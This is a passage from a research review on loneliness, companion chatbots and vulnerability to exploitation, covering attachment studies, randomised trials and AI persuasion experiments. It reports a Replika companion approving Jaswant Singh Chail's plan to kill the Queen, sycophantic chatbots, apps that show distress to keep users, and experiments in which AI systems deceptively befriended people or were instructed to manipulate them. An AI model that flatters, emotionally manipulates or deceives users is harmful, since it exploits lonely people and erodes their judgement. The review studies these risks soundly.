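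The effects are small. The study measured conspiracist worldview only in 2020, so some participants may already have held such views as teenagers and lost friends because of them. Paranoid tendencies or economic deprivation could also have caused both the loneliness and the beliefs.

Bertlich, Bräscher and colleagues (2025), in *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, repeatedly measured loneliness and conspiracy beliefs during the pandemic. They measured a general tendency to believe in conspiracies in one panel, which began with 1,604 people, and conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 in another, which had 1,502. They statistically separated lasting differences between people from changes within the same person. On average, lonelier people believed more in conspiracies. But feeling lonelier than usual did not predict stronger conspiracy beliefs at the next survey, nor did stronger beliefs predict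 later loneliness.

This is evidence against a quick effect in either direction, but not against a slow one. The first panel could reliably detect only medium-sized effects, and people with a strong conspiracy mentality were more likely to drop out. Bertlich and colleagues also cite experiments with mixed results. In one, exclusion increased belief in conspiracy theories. In another, recalling a lonely time made people feel lonelier but did not change their beliefs.

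Bierwiaczonek and colleagues suggest that lonely people may lack friends who would challenge a developing conspiracy belief, and may also want a community of believers or an explanation for their loneliness that does not blame them. The lack of friends to challenge a belief is especially relevant to chatbots, which could provide that challenge. Experiments have shown that conversations with a chatbot can reduce conspiracy belief, but a chatbot that agreed with everything would give a lonely person the impression that someone had checked the idea.

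### Lone attackers and the base-rate problem

Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert (2014) examined public information about 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe and found that about half appeared to have been socially isolated. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much isolation raises the risk of becoming a lone-actor terrorist. Journalists and neighbours may also be quicker to describe someone as a loner once they know about an attack.

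Even if the figure is right, it is very weak evidence about any particular isolated person. Suppose a country has 60 million adults, 20% of whom are isolated, and 30 adults carry out a lone attack over ten years. If half of the attackers are isolated, they make up 15 of the 12 million isolated adults, or 1 in 800,000.

| Invented figures | Adults | Attackers in ten years | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
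| Isolated | 12 million | 15 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Not isolated | 48 million | 15 | 1 in 3.2 million |

The chance for an isolated person follows from Bayes' rule:

P(attack given isolation) = P(isolation given attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(isolation)

= 0.5 × (30 ÷ 60 million) ÷ 0.2 = 1 in 800,000

In this example, isolation quadruples the risk, but only one in 800,000 isolated people ever attacks anyone. Monitoring all 12 million isolated people would also miss half of the attackers. Asking about radical beliefs as well would narrow the search, but Wolfowicz and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever commit radical violence. If a chatbot company reported every lonely user with extreme opinions, almost none of the people it reported would therefore go on to attack anyone.

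The same fourfold difference would matter much more for fraud, because fraud is far more common. If 5% of all adults were defrauded over some period, and isolated people again made up a fifth of the population, one in eight isolated people would be a victim, compared with one in 32 other people. Extra protection for isolated people could prevent much harm, even though most of them would never have needed it.

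In nearly two-thirds of the lone-attacker cases that Gill and colleagues studied, the attacker had told friends or family that they intended to take part in terrorism. Many lone attackers therefore had a potential guardian, someone who could have objected or raised the alarm, although a listener who shares the attacker's views may do neither. If people confide in a chatbot instead, this safeguard depends partly on how the chatbot responds.

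### Chatbots and violent intentions

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British-led troops shot hundreds of Indian civilians. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, among other charges. In October 2023, Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital, and a further five years on licence.

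Earlier that December, Chail had created a companion called Sarai on Replika, and the two exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he said that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this wise. He believed that he and Sarai would be together after his death. The sentencing remarks describe him as lonely, depressed and suicidal, and as particularly vulnerable to encouragement in that state.

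The judge also found that Chail had become psychotic, but only after he had formed and acted on homicidal thoughts. He had already applied for police and military posts in the hope of getting close to the royal family, so the chatbot probably did not give him the idea. The commercial companion chatbot approved of his plan to kill someone and may have strengthened his resolve or made him act sooner, but a single case cannot show what he would have done without it. The case also cannot isolate the effect of loneliness, because he was depressed and losing touch with reality at the same time.

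In 2025, Las Vegas police said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT in his planning, and US federal investigators said that the bomber of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs had asked an AI program about explosives. Looking up information is not evidence that a chatbot influenced someone's beliefs. As chatbots spread, more attackers will have used them, even if the conversations have no influence. If a fifth of adults talk to chatbots regularly, about a fifth of attackers can be expected to do so too.

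Experiments can test whether chatbots change people's beliefs, at least for milder beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues had people discuss political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a challenging one had the opposite effect. People also preferred the agreeable chatbots. The experiments concerned ordinary political opinions rather than support for violence, so they make it more plausible, but do not show, that Sarai's approval strengthened Chail's resolve.

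## Panel studies and randomised trials of attachment to chatbots

Chail expected to be with his chatbot after death. Few users expect that, but many think of a companion chatbot as a friend or partner. Such attachment could link loneliness to exploitation if lonely people become attached more readily and if attached people are easier to influence. Researchers have studied the second condition far less than they have studied who becomes attached and how chatbot use affects people's social lives.

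### Bonds with a figure that answers

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the term "para-social" for the closeness that audiences feel with radio and television performers. The performer chats to the camera as if to a friend, and regular viewers come to feel that they know him, although he does not know them. They can switch him off but cannot change how he treats them. One of Horton and Wohl's examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme in which a woman addressed the listener as her sweetheart. They thought it natural for lonely and isolated people to look for company in such programmes, and worried mainly when this replaced real social life.

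Unlike the Lonesome Gal, who had to say the same thing to everyone, a companion chatbot answers each user individually. If it stores what the user has told it, its operator can fit a request to that person's circumstances. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) compares companion chatbots with other things people grow attached to, using seven features. Celebrities share only one of these with the chatbots, that of seeming to have an inner life. Companion chatbots also respond to the individual, seem to empathise, are always available, approve of the user's feelings, don't judge, and can appear to need looking after. A person who would ignore a presenter's appeal to the whole audience may find it harder to ignore a chatbot that seems personally hurt, and some companion apps use displays of hurt to stop people leaving.

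Writers disagree about whether people's bonds with chatbots should still be called parasocial. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) rejects the label "parasocial mimicry" and treats these bonds as valid experiences, but warns that dependence on a chatbot can resemble dependence on a person. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) still defines the bond as one-way. Both positions are defensible, since the user and the chatbot respond to each other but only the user has feelings that can be hurt. The chatbot's company can also change it overnight without asking the user, a problem discussed in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026).

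Researchers also disagree about whether the bond is attachment in the sense that psychologists use for children and their parents, or for couples. An attached person tries to stay close to the other, is distressed by losing them, turns to them for comfort, and feels more confident in the wider world because of them. De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four signs. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn losing their chatbot more than losing any other technology, though less than losing a pet. The evidence that chatbots make people more confident in the wider world is weaker, as De Freitas acknowledges.

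Guler, Coskun and colleagues question this use of "attachment" in *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems* (2026), a reply to an article that compared conversations with AI to attachment. Several of the signs have simpler explanations. Someone who opens an app every night before bed may just have a habit, and people are also sad when a favourite television series ends. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025) applies 50 years of research on close relationships and finds that conversations with chatbots have some characteristics of such relationships.

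Other writers prefer the term addiction. *What is Digital Attachment?* criticises the debate for swinging between treating these bonds as an addictive illness and treating them as harmless company. Time spent with a chatbot is a poor way to decide between the two. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, but people who used the chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being, particularly if they used them intensively. Emotional dependence is more useful to measure when studying exploitation. A dependent person feels a need for the chatbot and distress without it, and that distress gives the operator leverage whether psychologists call the bond attachment,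 addiction or habit.

### Who becomes attached

Lonely people seem to be concentrated on particular chatbot apps. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, used a language model to search app reviews and found mentions of loneliness in 19.5% of Replika reviews but only 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. Reviewers are not typical users, and an app that advertises friendship invites comments about loneliness, but a nearly fiftyfold difference is hard to dismiss. A study that recruits general chatbot users could easily miss the people most likely to form a bond.

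Users do not always describe their chatbot use as companionship. In the Character.AI survey, only 11.8% of people gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot they used most. Using chatbots as companions is also common among young people. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion and a third had chosen to discuss something important with one instead of a real person.

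Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether loneliness comes before or after chatbot use. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that between 26% and 30% of the participants were using chatbots socially at any one time. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so not all of it was companionship.

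The results differed between two measures. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, which measures loneliness rather than number of contacts. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of how socially connected people felt, those who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected.

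Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broader measure captures something close to a person's stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly alter. That is reasonable, but the second link could also be a chance result. The analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn urge caution. The study did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so worsening depression could have increased both chatbot use and loneliness. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

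The link from loneliness to later chatbot use appeared with both measures, which makes it the more credible of the two links. If it is causal, loneliness increases people's exposure to chatbots.

The evidence on people with few social contacts conflicts. In the Character.AI survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and more willing to tell chatbots personal information, which is useful to anyone who wants to exploit them. But together, network size, age, gender and the other characteristics studied explained only about 3% of the variation in either outcome, and single people were slightly less likely than others to use chatbots mainly for companionship.

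Silicon Canals, a technology news site, describes a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in four countries in which people with larger social networks were more strongly attached to chatbots, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The two surveys measured different things, since somebody may use a chatbot mainly for entertainment and still grow fond of it. Even so, the larger survey is a reason not to assume that attached users have nobody else.

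A person's attachment style, or general way of relating to other people, may matter more than loneliness or the number of friends they have. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) surveyed 277 active users of companion chatbots, mostly recruited from online communities for Replika. More than half talked to their companion several times a day, and 26% described it as a romantic partner. The survey measured loneliness, emotional intimacy with the chatbot, and attachment style. Secure people are comfortable with closeness, avoidant people keep their distance, anxious people fear abandonment, and ambivalent people both want closeness and withdraw from it.

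| Attachment style | Share of users | Change in intimacy per point of loneliness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 55.2% | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.02 |
| Avoidant | 10.1% | +0.37 | 0.06 to 0.69 |
| Anxious | 18.1% | +0.10 | −0.07 to 0.27 |
| Ambivalent | 16.6% | +0.26 | 0.06 to 0.47 |

Among users with avoidant or ambivalent attachment, the lonelier ones felt closer to their chatbot. Lonelier users with secure attachment felt less close to theirs, but this association was not statistically significant. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that a chatbot feels safe to people who find human closeness risky, because they control it and it won't reject them.

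This moderation applies to the link between loneliness and intimacy, and intimacy is not a direct measure of susceptibility. The avoidant group also contained only about 28 people, and the weak result for anxious users fits poorly with research on seeing human qualities in objects, where attachment anxiety was a better predictor than loneliness. These results suggest that asking about loneliness would be a poor way to identify attached users. Older users in this sample reported more intimacy, and age was about twice as strongly associated with intimacy as loneliness was. This is relevant because much of the evidence on fraud concerns older people.

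All 277 people had already chosen to use a companion, and those who tried one and disliked it would not be in a Replika forum. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* avoids this problem by assigning people to use the chatbot. As the researchers had predicted, those who most wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human. People who saw it as more human also reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. The study randomised only chatbot use, so something else about these people may explain both patterns.

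### Weeks of use and the company of other people

The largest trial found that talking to AI made people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 adults took part. By the end, the AI group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the other group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family, but they rated the AI conversations as pleasant.

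Before the trial began, the researchers set out opposing predictions in their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). Talking to AI might help people deal with their worries or encourage them to dwell on them, and it might make people more willing to see their friends or replace those friends. The more pessimistic prediction was right in both cases. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, which would leave people less inclined to go out or phone someone.

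A trial this large can detect very small harms. The researchers expected a fifth of the 10,000 participants to drop out, and the remaining 8,000 would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, that is about an eighth of a point. Few people would notice such a change in themselves, but it could matter across millions of users. Unequal dropout could distort an effect that small, for example if people who disliked talking to AI left the treatment group, but a pilot with 1,000 people found no difference in dropout between the groups.

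Fréget and colleagues also planned to test whether the effect depended on how lonely people were at the start, splitting them at a score of 5 on the three-item UCLA scale. This comparison matters most for judging whether AI conversations harm lonely people more than others. The standard error of the difference between the two halves is twice that of the overall effect, so a trial of 8,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. If the conversations made lonely people worse off by 0.12 standard deviations and everyone else by 0.06, even a trial this large would probably miss the difference.

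The control group had no daily task, so the harm might come from spending a month thinking about one's problems every day, which people could do with a diary too. Participants also used general tools such as ChatGPT because researchers asked them to, whereas people who seek out a companion app may benefit more or become more dependent. But some people in the control group will have talked to AI anyway, which makes the measured effect smaller than the true one.

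UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting another new student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal on loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing.

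Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of empathy cannot explain the result. Students more often responded in kind to a person, and Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. De Freitas objects that the paired students had briefly met face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Unlike a chatbot, the human partner was also a possible friend on the same campus.

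The trial did not find that Sam made anyone lonelier, but this does not contradict the French result. With about 100 students in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, more than six times the smallest effect the French trial was designed to find. Li and colleagues also studied people surrounded by potential friends. Dunn, the senior author, thinks a chatbot could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults.

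The four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI cannot show that chatbots cause loneliness, although it is often cited as evidence that they do. Every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who didn't. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 981 people were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

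In an earlier version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less. This widely quoted result is a correlation. Participants chose how long to talk, so those having a lonely month may have talked more. Surveys of fraud victims have the same problem.

Some results are more favourable to chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with a control group. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students assigned a well-being chatbot became less lonely, and felt closer to their university, than students who were not assigned one. In another experiment that Dunn worked on, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. A chatbot that encourages its users to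 talk to other people may therefore have the opposite effect to one that only keeps them company.

### Relief after each session and loss over weeks

De Freitas and colleagues have the best evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. In one experiment, 15 minutes with a chatbot lowered loneliness from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale, about as much as 15 minutes with a human stranger. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. In another experiment, a caring chatbot lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, while an unemotional assistant built on the same model lowered it by 2.1. Feeling heard seemed to account for most of that difference.

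They also ran a week-long study in which one group talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day and a control group only answered questions about loneliness. The chatbot group's average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 afterwards. The fall was largest on the first day and about the same size on each day after that. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), but the results still held when the researchers included the dropouts.

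The relief did not build up from day to day. The chatbot group's loneliness score before sessions averaged 36.6 over the week, while the control group scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. People who had talked to the chatbot the day before were therefore about as lonely as people who had never used it. De Freitas likewise describes the benefit as lasting for a while but not accumulating. The control group also became less lonely during the week, so a fall in loneliness among chatbot users is weak evidence of a benefit unless researchers compare them with non-users.

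This temporary benefit is compatible with a loss over several weeks. For example, each session might lower a person's loneliness by 6 points until the next morning, but the conversations might also replace some of their time with friends, which adds one point of loneliness a week.

| Invented figures | Before a session | After a session | Same person without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 40 | 34 | 40 |
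| After four weeks | 44 | 38 | 40 |

A user could feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month. They are likely to credit the chatbot with the relief, which they can feel, but unlikely to blame it for the added loneliness, because they don't see the dinners they would otherwise have had. Timing also affects what a study finds. For example, after four weeks, researchers who asked straight after a session might conclude that the chatbot had made this user 2 points less lonely, while those who asked just before one might conclude that it had made them 4 points lonelier. De Freitas and colleagues compared scores after each session with the control group's, while Fréget and colleagues asked at the end of the month, without tying the questions to a conversation.

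Lonely people may get more relief from each session, which would give them more reason to return. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research by De Freitas and colleagues, states that the chatbot works better for lonelier people. But their loneliness scores could fall more even if the chatbot did not help them more, because people who score high once tend to score lower the next time, and people who are hardly lonely have little room to improve. Only a comparison with equally lonely people who did not use the chatbot would show whether it caused the larger fall. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

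If loneliness leads people to chatbots and chatbots make them lonelier, each could feed the other. How far this goes depends on the strength of both links. Suppose that each extra point of loneliness adds *a* points of chatbot use, and each extra point of use adds *b* points of loneliness. An initial rise of one point then grows to

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − ab)

as long as ab is less than 1. If both links are 0.2, the total is 1.04 points, so the loop adds almost nothing. If both are 0.7, it is 1.96 points, and the loop nearly doubles the original rise. The existing studies give little reason to expect links as strong as that in the average user. A minority for whom both links are strong could still get into serious trouble without having much effect on the average.

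### Flattery, advice and trust

Chatbots could also weaken people's relationships by making human company seem worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five preregistered studies of AI that affirmed users' views, with 3,075 participants. In the longest study, a representative sample of Americans used such an AI for three weeks. They became less satisfied with their real social interactions, and nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

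That result matters for exploitation because a chatbot that agrees with everything is a poor replacement for the protection that friends and relatives provide. The extra dinners that people ate alone in the French trial could also weaken that protection.

When Ibrahim and colleagues let participants choose between styles of response, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. People who choose an adviser for that reason may well follow bad advice, but they could also ask for advice without following it. Most of the other studies provide even less evidence on this, because they measure loneliness, intimacy or dependence, and not whether attached users believe what the chatbot tells them or do what it suggests.

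Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it. Trust may lead to dependence, dependence may lead to trust, or some people may be more inclined to both. A questionnaire about trust also cannot show whether someone would act on a false claim. Ciriello and colleagues used a five-statement intimacy scale that includes "My AI companion cares deeply for me". A high score therefore partly reflects a belief about the chatbot that is probably false, but it does not show whether the person would believe the chatbot about money.

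One experiment suggests that attachment anxiety could offer some protection. Omri Gillath and colleagues (2021), cited by Ciriello and colleagues, found that making people feel secure increased their trust in AI, while making them feel anxious about relationships reduced it. If the same is true of companion chatbots, the people most worried about rejection might start out wary. Weeks of reassurance from a chatbot could then remove that wariness, an effect that a single laboratory session would not detect.

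De Freitas predicts that strengthening a user's attachment to a chatbot would make its displays of distress more effective at keeping the user in conversation. Researchers could test whether attachment also makes people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice. They would measure participants' loneliness, then randomly assign half to several weeks of personal conversation with a chatbot and half to practical tasks with it. The chatbot would then recommend the same poor but harmless purchase to a random half of each group. If the recommendation persuaded more people in the personal conversation group, attachment would have made them more susceptible, and researchers could use the loneliness scores to see whether lonely people were affected most.

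## Experiments on persuasion and deception by AI

In a small trial modelled on romance-baiting scams, an AI system befriended people by text for a week and then asked them for a favour. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether lonely people are more susceptible to AI, but it compared the AI with a human rather than lonely people with others. Much larger experiments have measured how far AI changes political opinions, investment choices and donations, but their main results are also averages across all participants.

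### A week of texting

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant texted with two partners for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each, without knowing that one of them was an AI. Both partners used trust-building tactics from scammers' playbooks but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Thirty-two people started the study and 22 finished.

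Participants trusted the AI more than the human (p = .007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and feelings of connection, and less certain for reliability (p = .076). Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. One participant said that talking to it "made me feel heard and understood".

The AI persuaded 46% of participants (ten people) to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). Both figures are very uncertain because the numbers are so small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human partners. Because the same people received both requests, a test of the difference depends on those who agreed to only one. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six agreed only to the AI and none only to the human, which gives p = .03. If one of the four turned the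 AI down, the split is seven to one and p rises to .07, so the result for compliance is less certain than the result for trust.

The two requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, each with its own pretext. Some participants may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who did the texting as part of their regular work, whereas real scammers, as Gressel and colleagues point out, have months of practice. The trial shows that an AI can outdo conscientious amateurs at making friends by text, but it doesn't show that an AI can outdo professional scammers.

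Participants came from the first author's university community and its networks, and most had degrees. The researchers screened out people in severe distress. This was right in a study that deceived people about a friendship, but it excluded some of those whose susceptibility is most uncertain. Gressel and colleagues suggest that if an AI can deceive people who are used to technology, the threat to more vulnerable groups may be greater. That may be so, but it assumes that vulnerable people are easier to deceive, which a trial would need to test. Someone in distress might be eager for a friend, or might be too wary or too tired to reply. The trial does suggest that people who are not in severe distress can become fond of a chatbot within a week and do what it asks.

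### How scammers choose their targets

For the same paper, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, mainly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held higher positions, such as team leader or money launderer. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built trust. Senior staff then took over to extract money.

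Weeks of conversation take a lot of labour, so scam workers sort their targets early. Gressel and colleagues, drawing partly on earlier research, report that workers infer a person's wealth from their job, lifestyle or assets. They also judge how easy the person seems to manipulate, looking for signs such as loneliness, eagerness for connection, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. Workers drop people who have little money, rarely answer or keep expressing doubts. One survivor said workers had to find out a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, after which the team decided whether to continue.

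This selection increases lonely people's exposure, at least if they have savings. It could also make victims lonelier than average even if loneliness had no effect on susceptibility. Suppose scammers contact 1,000 people, 200 of them lonely. They pursue half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others, and 5% of those pursued in each group pay. Five victims will be lonely and four will not, so lonely people will make up 56% of the victims but only 20% of those contacted. A survey of victims would therefore show a strong link with loneliness.

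The scammers evidently believe that lonely people are easier to deceive, and their belief deserves some weight because they lose money if they are wrong. But they learn only from the people they pursue. If they drop sociable people after three messages, they never find out how many would have paid.

In 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, every scam insider said that AI was part of the daily work. Workers used ChatGPT to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies. None described a scam run entirely by AI, and some said that forced labour was still cheaper. If AI becomes cheaper, scammers may care less whether a target is lonely or has money, because a wasted conversation will cost them almost nothing.

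### Manipulation in finance, health and politics

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues is much larger, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some then discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly argued for one side. Others read equally one-sided cards. All participants then chose again and decided whether to back their choice with part of a small bonus.

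The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in one condition, and in the other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The table shows the odds of two outcomes after the conversation relative to the odds after reading the cards, so 1 means the conversation worked no better than reading. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate (95% interval) | Given only the goal (95% interval) |
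|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) |
| Finance: changed sides | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) |
| Health: changed sides | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial pack | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) |

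The effects were strongest in finance. Among people who had first favoured the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 35% after reading the cards. The effect on real money was smaller. Of those who talked to the model, 62% put bonus money into their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. The bonus was only about a dollar, so this is weak evidence of what someone would do with their savings.

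The model's results in health were weak partly because the health cards it was compared with, which looked like reviews from other users, were more convincing than the cards in the other two domains. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made it duller on that subject. A model that persuades few people to change supplements could therefore still be dangerous on financial questions.

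The researchers used another language model to count manipulative tactics, but only in the policy conversations. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the model given only a goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded about policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when people resisted.

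The judge's list of eight tactics did not include affection, flattery or showing interest in the person's life. Participants in the texting trial praised their AI partner for such qualities. Counting threats and guilt trips could therefore miss the kind of influence most likely to work on someone who wants company.

The study also found large differences between countries, with people in India differing significantly from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons pooled participants who had talked to the model with those who had only read the cards, so they show that Indian participants made different choices but not that the AI influenced them more. Akbulut and colleagues did not study companionship, romance or personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable people, and leave these topics to future research.

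### How AI persuades people about politics

Political experiments give the most precise estimates of how persuasive AI is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. In one of the three experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

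The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to a person's moral values and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences, both did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues report that Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) also found that facts and evidence were what worked when AI systems talked to voters in the United States, Canada and Poland.

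AI models can persuade people with inaccurate claims. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 19% of the models' claims were more false than true, and the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. Explicitly telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims.

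Researchers disagreed until recently about whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence of an overall difference. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found AI more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade. In the strongest test so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and champion debaters. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1), even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours.

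The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their feeling that a partner had lied had almost no correlation (.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

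In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI or a professional fundraiser asked participants for money in a text conversation. Participants weren't told which they were talking to, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). An AI can therefore be better than a human at asking for donations. The marching band experiment showed that excluded students give more to a human who asks, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not exclude anyone first, so the two results don't establish how much excluded people would give to an AI.

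All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. This matters for isolated people because, if they have no close friends, the advice that competes with a chatbot's may come mostly from strangers, whom the AI can out-persuade.

### Personalisation

A persuader who knew that someone was lonely could tailor their approach to it, so experiments that give the AI personal information are relevant even when they are not about loneliness. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told some models what the participant thought about the issue and why. They trained others on data that also included characteristics such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and every method added less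 than one point.

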